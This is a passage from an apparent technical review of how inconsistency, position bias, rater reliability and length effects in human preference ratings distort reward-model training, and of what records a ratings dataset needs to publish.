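The developer can learn more from the same 200 repeats by showing half of them with the replies swapped. Suppose the results are:

| | Chose the same reply | Switched replies |
|---|---|---|
| Same order (100 repeats) | 88 | 12 |
| Reversed order (100 repeats) | 72 | 28 |

The 12 switches in the first row measure instability. They can't come from a position habit, because the replies stayed in place and a rater who favors the left-hand reply would choose the same one both times. If the reversed repeats contain about as much instability, it accounts for 12 of the 28 switches in the second row, and position accounts for the other 16. With samples of this size, the 16-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

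The developer can find out which position raters favor by looking at where they clicked. A rater who switches replies after a reversal has clicked the same position twice. Instability alone should produce about as many of these repeat clicks on the left as on the right. If 22 of the 28 were on the left, raters as a group would favor the left. An even split would suggest that some raters favor the left and others the right.

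The developer doesn't need repeats to detect that most raters favor the same side. If the order was random in all 10,000 comparisons and raters had no such habit, the left-hand reply should win half the time, give or take one percentage point. But if some raters favor the left and others the right, their habits cancel out in that total, and only repeats with the order reversed reveal them. Using half the repeats for this leaves only 100 to measure instability, which makes that estimate less precise.

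### Changing the task

Some corrections change what raters see, so they must be made before rating starts. Eckman and colleagues advise writing survey questions at an eighth-grade reading level or below and putting definitions in the question, because people rarely open a link to read one. They expect these practices to help raters too but know of no study that has tested this. Some evidence suggests that redesigning a task improves what a model learns. In the delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that a model learned to drive better from answers to reworded questions. Splitting two labels across two screens also improved models that detect offensive language.

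Ghafouri and colleagues suggest replacing a vague word like "quality" with separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity. Rating this way takes longer, and someone still has to decide how much each answer counts. Examples can clarify a question, but they can also narrow how people interpret it. Eckman and colleagues report that when survey questions give only common examples, people forget to mention less common ones. Raters can similarly rely on the examples in their instructions, which can make a model look better in tests than it is.

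Raters can report doubt if they are allowed to call a tie or say how strongly they prefer a reply. A developer can then train only on the clearer preferences, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did after finding that slight preferences were less stable. Huang, Zong and colleagues tested a similar filter in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026). They removed the comparisons in which raters had reported the least confidence, then trained a small language model with direct preference optimization. The model's win rate rose from 43.7% to 45.2% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests that uses an AI judge. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, its win rate fell from 39.5% to 38.7%, although the length-adjusted rate rose slightly.

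Filtering out low-confidence ratings, like discarding ties, can exaggerate small differences between replies. It also makes the model learn more from raters who sound sure of themselves, whether or not they are right.

Randomizing the order of the replies takes almost no effort and, on average, cancels the advantage of being shown first. Suppose 48% of raters prefer reply A, and the reply shown first gains 5 percentage points. If A always comes first, it wins with 53%. If A comes first half the time, it gets 53% when shown first and 43% when shown second, which averages to 48%.

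Randomizing the order of whole items conflicts with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the item the model would learn most from as the next one to rate. Eckman and colleagues note that such algorithms don't account for how one item can affect a rater's judgment of the next.

### Weighting and excluding raters

After collecting the ratings, a developer can give less weight to raters who fail the checks. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each rater's contribution to the training penalty by a reliability score, so that a score of 0 excludes the rater. Nobody yet knows whether this improves reward models, and a developer can easily exclude the wrong people.

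Screening raters by how often they agree with themselves can misclassify some of them by chance. If a developer has each rater judge 20 items twice and excludes anyone who gives the same judgment both times on fewer than 14, about 9% of raters with a true agreement rate of 80% will fail, and a quarter of those with a true rate of 60% will pass.

Some raters also get harder comparisons. A nurse who compares two similar medical answers may change her choice more often than someone who compares greetings, even if she is more careful. Giving all raters the same repeated items would make it fairer to compare their consistency, as long as those items suit everyone's expertise.

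Excluding inconsistent raters could remove honest uncertainty from the data, even if consistency were measured perfectly. Suppose 60 of 100 raters firmly prefer reply A, and the other 40 see little difference and choose at random. A gets about 80 votes and the other reply about 20. If the developer excludes the 40 for being inconsistent, A gets every remaining vote, and the reward model learns that A is overwhelmingly better, although four in ten raters could hardly tell the replies apart.

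Weights can also make a group of raters resemble the population. Eckman and colleagues cite studies in which models made different predictions depending on whether men or women had labeled the training data. If 80 of 100 raters are under 40 but only half the population is, a developer could count each younger rater as 0.625 of a person and each older one as 2.5. The two groups would then have equal influence, but the result would be only about as precise as one from 64 equally weighted raters, because half the weight would rest on 20 people. Weighting also can't correct for characteristics the developer didn't record, and some crowdworkers give false personal details to protect their privacy. Eckman and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether these weights improve trained models.

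### Modeling each rater's errors

Instead of excluding raters, a developer can estimate what kinds of mistakes each one makes. The simplest way is to add a number for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r_A − r_B)))

The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that β measures how closely a rater's choices follow the replies' scores. If reply A scores 1 point higher than reply B, a rater with a β of 2 chooses A 88% of the time, while a rater with a β of 0.2 chooses it only 55% of the time. β can account for some raters being noisier than others, but not for a rater who favors ties or the reply on the left.

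Huang, Zong and colleagues use a more flexible method, which goes back to a 1979 statistics paper. For each possible true answer ("A", "B" or "tie"), it estimates how often each rater would give each of the three responses. Since nobody knows the true answers, the method estimates them from the votes and its current estimates of the raters' error rates. It then re-estimates the error rates from those answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

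The result can overturn a majority. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time votes for A, and two raters who are right 60% of the time vote for B. If their errors are independent and A and B were equally likely to begin with, the odds in favor of A are:

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

A therefore has an 80% chance of being the right answer, even though it lost the vote.

On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, the method classed 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting. The researchers left all ties out of training and gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. The Arena-Hard win rate of the model trained with direct preference optimization rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Removing low-confidence comparisons alone achieved about half of that gain.

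Modeling raters' errors improved results in 32 of 36 cases across two datasets, two starting models, three training methods and three measures. Fifteen of those improvements were statistically significant. The largest gains came where the ordinary method had failed badly. On one dataset, for example, the ordinary method cut a model's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%, and modeling raters' errors raised it only to 26.1%. AI judges scored both benchmarks, so the study doesn't show that people would prefer the new models.

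The second dataset, HelpSteer2, raises another doubt because it doesn't identify its raters. The researchers treated all the ratings in the same list position, such as first or second, as if they came from one rater. Results still improved, and the researchers think these positions reflect real differences in how people rated. But ratings in the same position may come from different people, so some of the benefit may have come from discarding contested comparisons rather than from identifying reliable raters.

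This way of modeling errors can also do harm, because it assumes that every comparison has one true answer. Huang, Zong and colleagues say the method isn't meant to force a single correct answer on people, but it still scores raters by how well their choices match the inferred answers. If seven raters always prefer short replies and three always prefer detailed ones, the method will label the short replies correct and the three raters' choices mistakes. In the extreme, their votes for a detailed reply would count as evidence for the short one. The minority would then have less influence than under a simple vote, even though its members answered consistently and honestly.

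### Removing the effect of a feature

A developer can subtract the estimated effect of length from replies' scores, as Arena.ai does for its leaderboard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluations that control for length, but notes that one user may want the detail that another finds verbose.

Correcting scores for length can also remove credit for useful content. Suppose raters add 0.5 to a reply's score for a warning to see a doctor and don't care about length, but replies with the warning are 100 words longer. In a statistical model that includes only length, each extra 100 words will appear to add 0.5. After the developer subtracts this, a reply with the warning scores no higher than one without it. If giving the warning properly takes 150 extra words, the reply scores 0.25 lower than one without the warning.

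Adding the warning to the statistical model solves the problem only if some short replies include it and some long replies leave it out. Controlled rewrites are a better guide to how much to subtract. If padding a reply with 100 empty words raises its score by 0.1, the developer has a reason to subtract only 0.1.

Reversing labels is a blunter correction. To counter LMArena voters' dislike of refusals, Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on up to 1,000 comparisons that most clearly paired a harmful reply with a refusal, then trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and the model's other abilities did not measurably decline.

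This is good evidence that a small number of labels can have a large effect. But the voters may well have wanted the replies they chose, so reversing their votes may have replaced their preferences with a safety policy. The change also reordered a leaderboard based on the votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A developer may have good reason to make such a change, but should describe it as a policy decision, because readers will otherwise assume the leaderboard shows what voters preferred.

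### Would a better model of noise be enough?

Statisticians can argue that all these corrections should be made in a single model that includes terms for each rater's reliability, the position of the replies, their length and the threshold for calling a tie. Ghafouri and colleagues hold that the faults differ in kind, and add that standard noise models work poorly when inconsistency is linked to leniency, as in PluriHarms.

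That argument is weak, because a model can easily include a term for how lenient each rater is. The table of errors that Huang, Zong and colleagues estimate for each rater would have much the same effect. Some of the separate treatments are also in effect noise models, because excluding non-attitudes and giving less weight to unstable preferences both amount to multiplying a rating by a number between 0 and 1.

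However, a model can estimate an effect only if the data contain the right variation. If reply A always appeared first, no model can separate a preference for A from a preference for the first position. Nor can a model estimate the effect of different wording if every rater saw the same wording. Estimating the terms of a richer model therefore still requires repeats, reversals and rewrites.

Some faults remain even when the data are varied. If a rater understood "helpful" as "comforting", their answers don't show which reply they found more informative, and the developer has to ask again. If nearly all raters believe the same falsehood about blood clots, a model that learns from their agreement will become more confident in it. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, no method can recover a preference from someone who had none. A better noise model is enough to correct errors that shift answers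 by a regular amount, such as a habit of choosing the reply in a certain position or a lenient use of the scale, but misunderstanding and missing knowledge require a better question or a better-informed rater.

### What a dataset must document

Outsiders can run these checks only if the developer publishes enough about how it collected the ratings. The American Association for Public Opinion Research launched its Transparency Initiative for polling firms in 2014. Firms that join agree to disclose the wording and order of their questions, how they recruited respondents and how they weighted the answers. Eckman and colleagues cite an analysis that found members' polls more accurate than those of other firms. Careful firms may be more willing to join, however, so this doesn't prove that disclosure improves polls.

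For AI datasets, they recommend publishing the instructions (with examples and test questions), the exact wording raters saw, information about the raters, and whether social scientists or subject experts took part. They praise the InstructGPT paper, among others, for its openness. To repeat the checks in this section, an outsider also needs the individual ratings and a record of how each one was produced.

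| What the dataset should contain | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every version of the instructions and screens, with dates | What raters were asked, and whether a change in wording shifted their answers |
| Each individual rating, with a random ID for the rater | How consistent each rater was, how often raters disagreed, and how far results cluster by rater |
| The position of each reply, and a mark on every repeat | Instability and position habits |
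| The time of each rating and the order of items | Skimming, and changes over a session |
| Ties, skipped items and rejected ratings, with the reason | Whether exclusions changed the result |
| Recruitment, pay, vendor and rater background | Who is missing, and whether raters at one company answer alike |

Many datasets lack some of these records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that timestamps are often available, but that rater IDs are less reliable. Developers also need to state their exclusion rules precisely. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that it removed 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete replies, failed attention checks or "other abnormal annotator behaviors". The count is useful, but the last reason is too vague for an outsider to reproduce the exclusions.

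Publishing more about raters can put their privacy at risk, because someone who knows a rater's country, age and working hours might be able to identify them without a name. A developer could publish random IDs, broad age groups and the time since each session began instead of the exact time of day, and let researchers see more detail under a data-use agreement. The published records would still be enough to measure how often raters agree, whether they favor answers in a certain position, and how their ratings change over a session.
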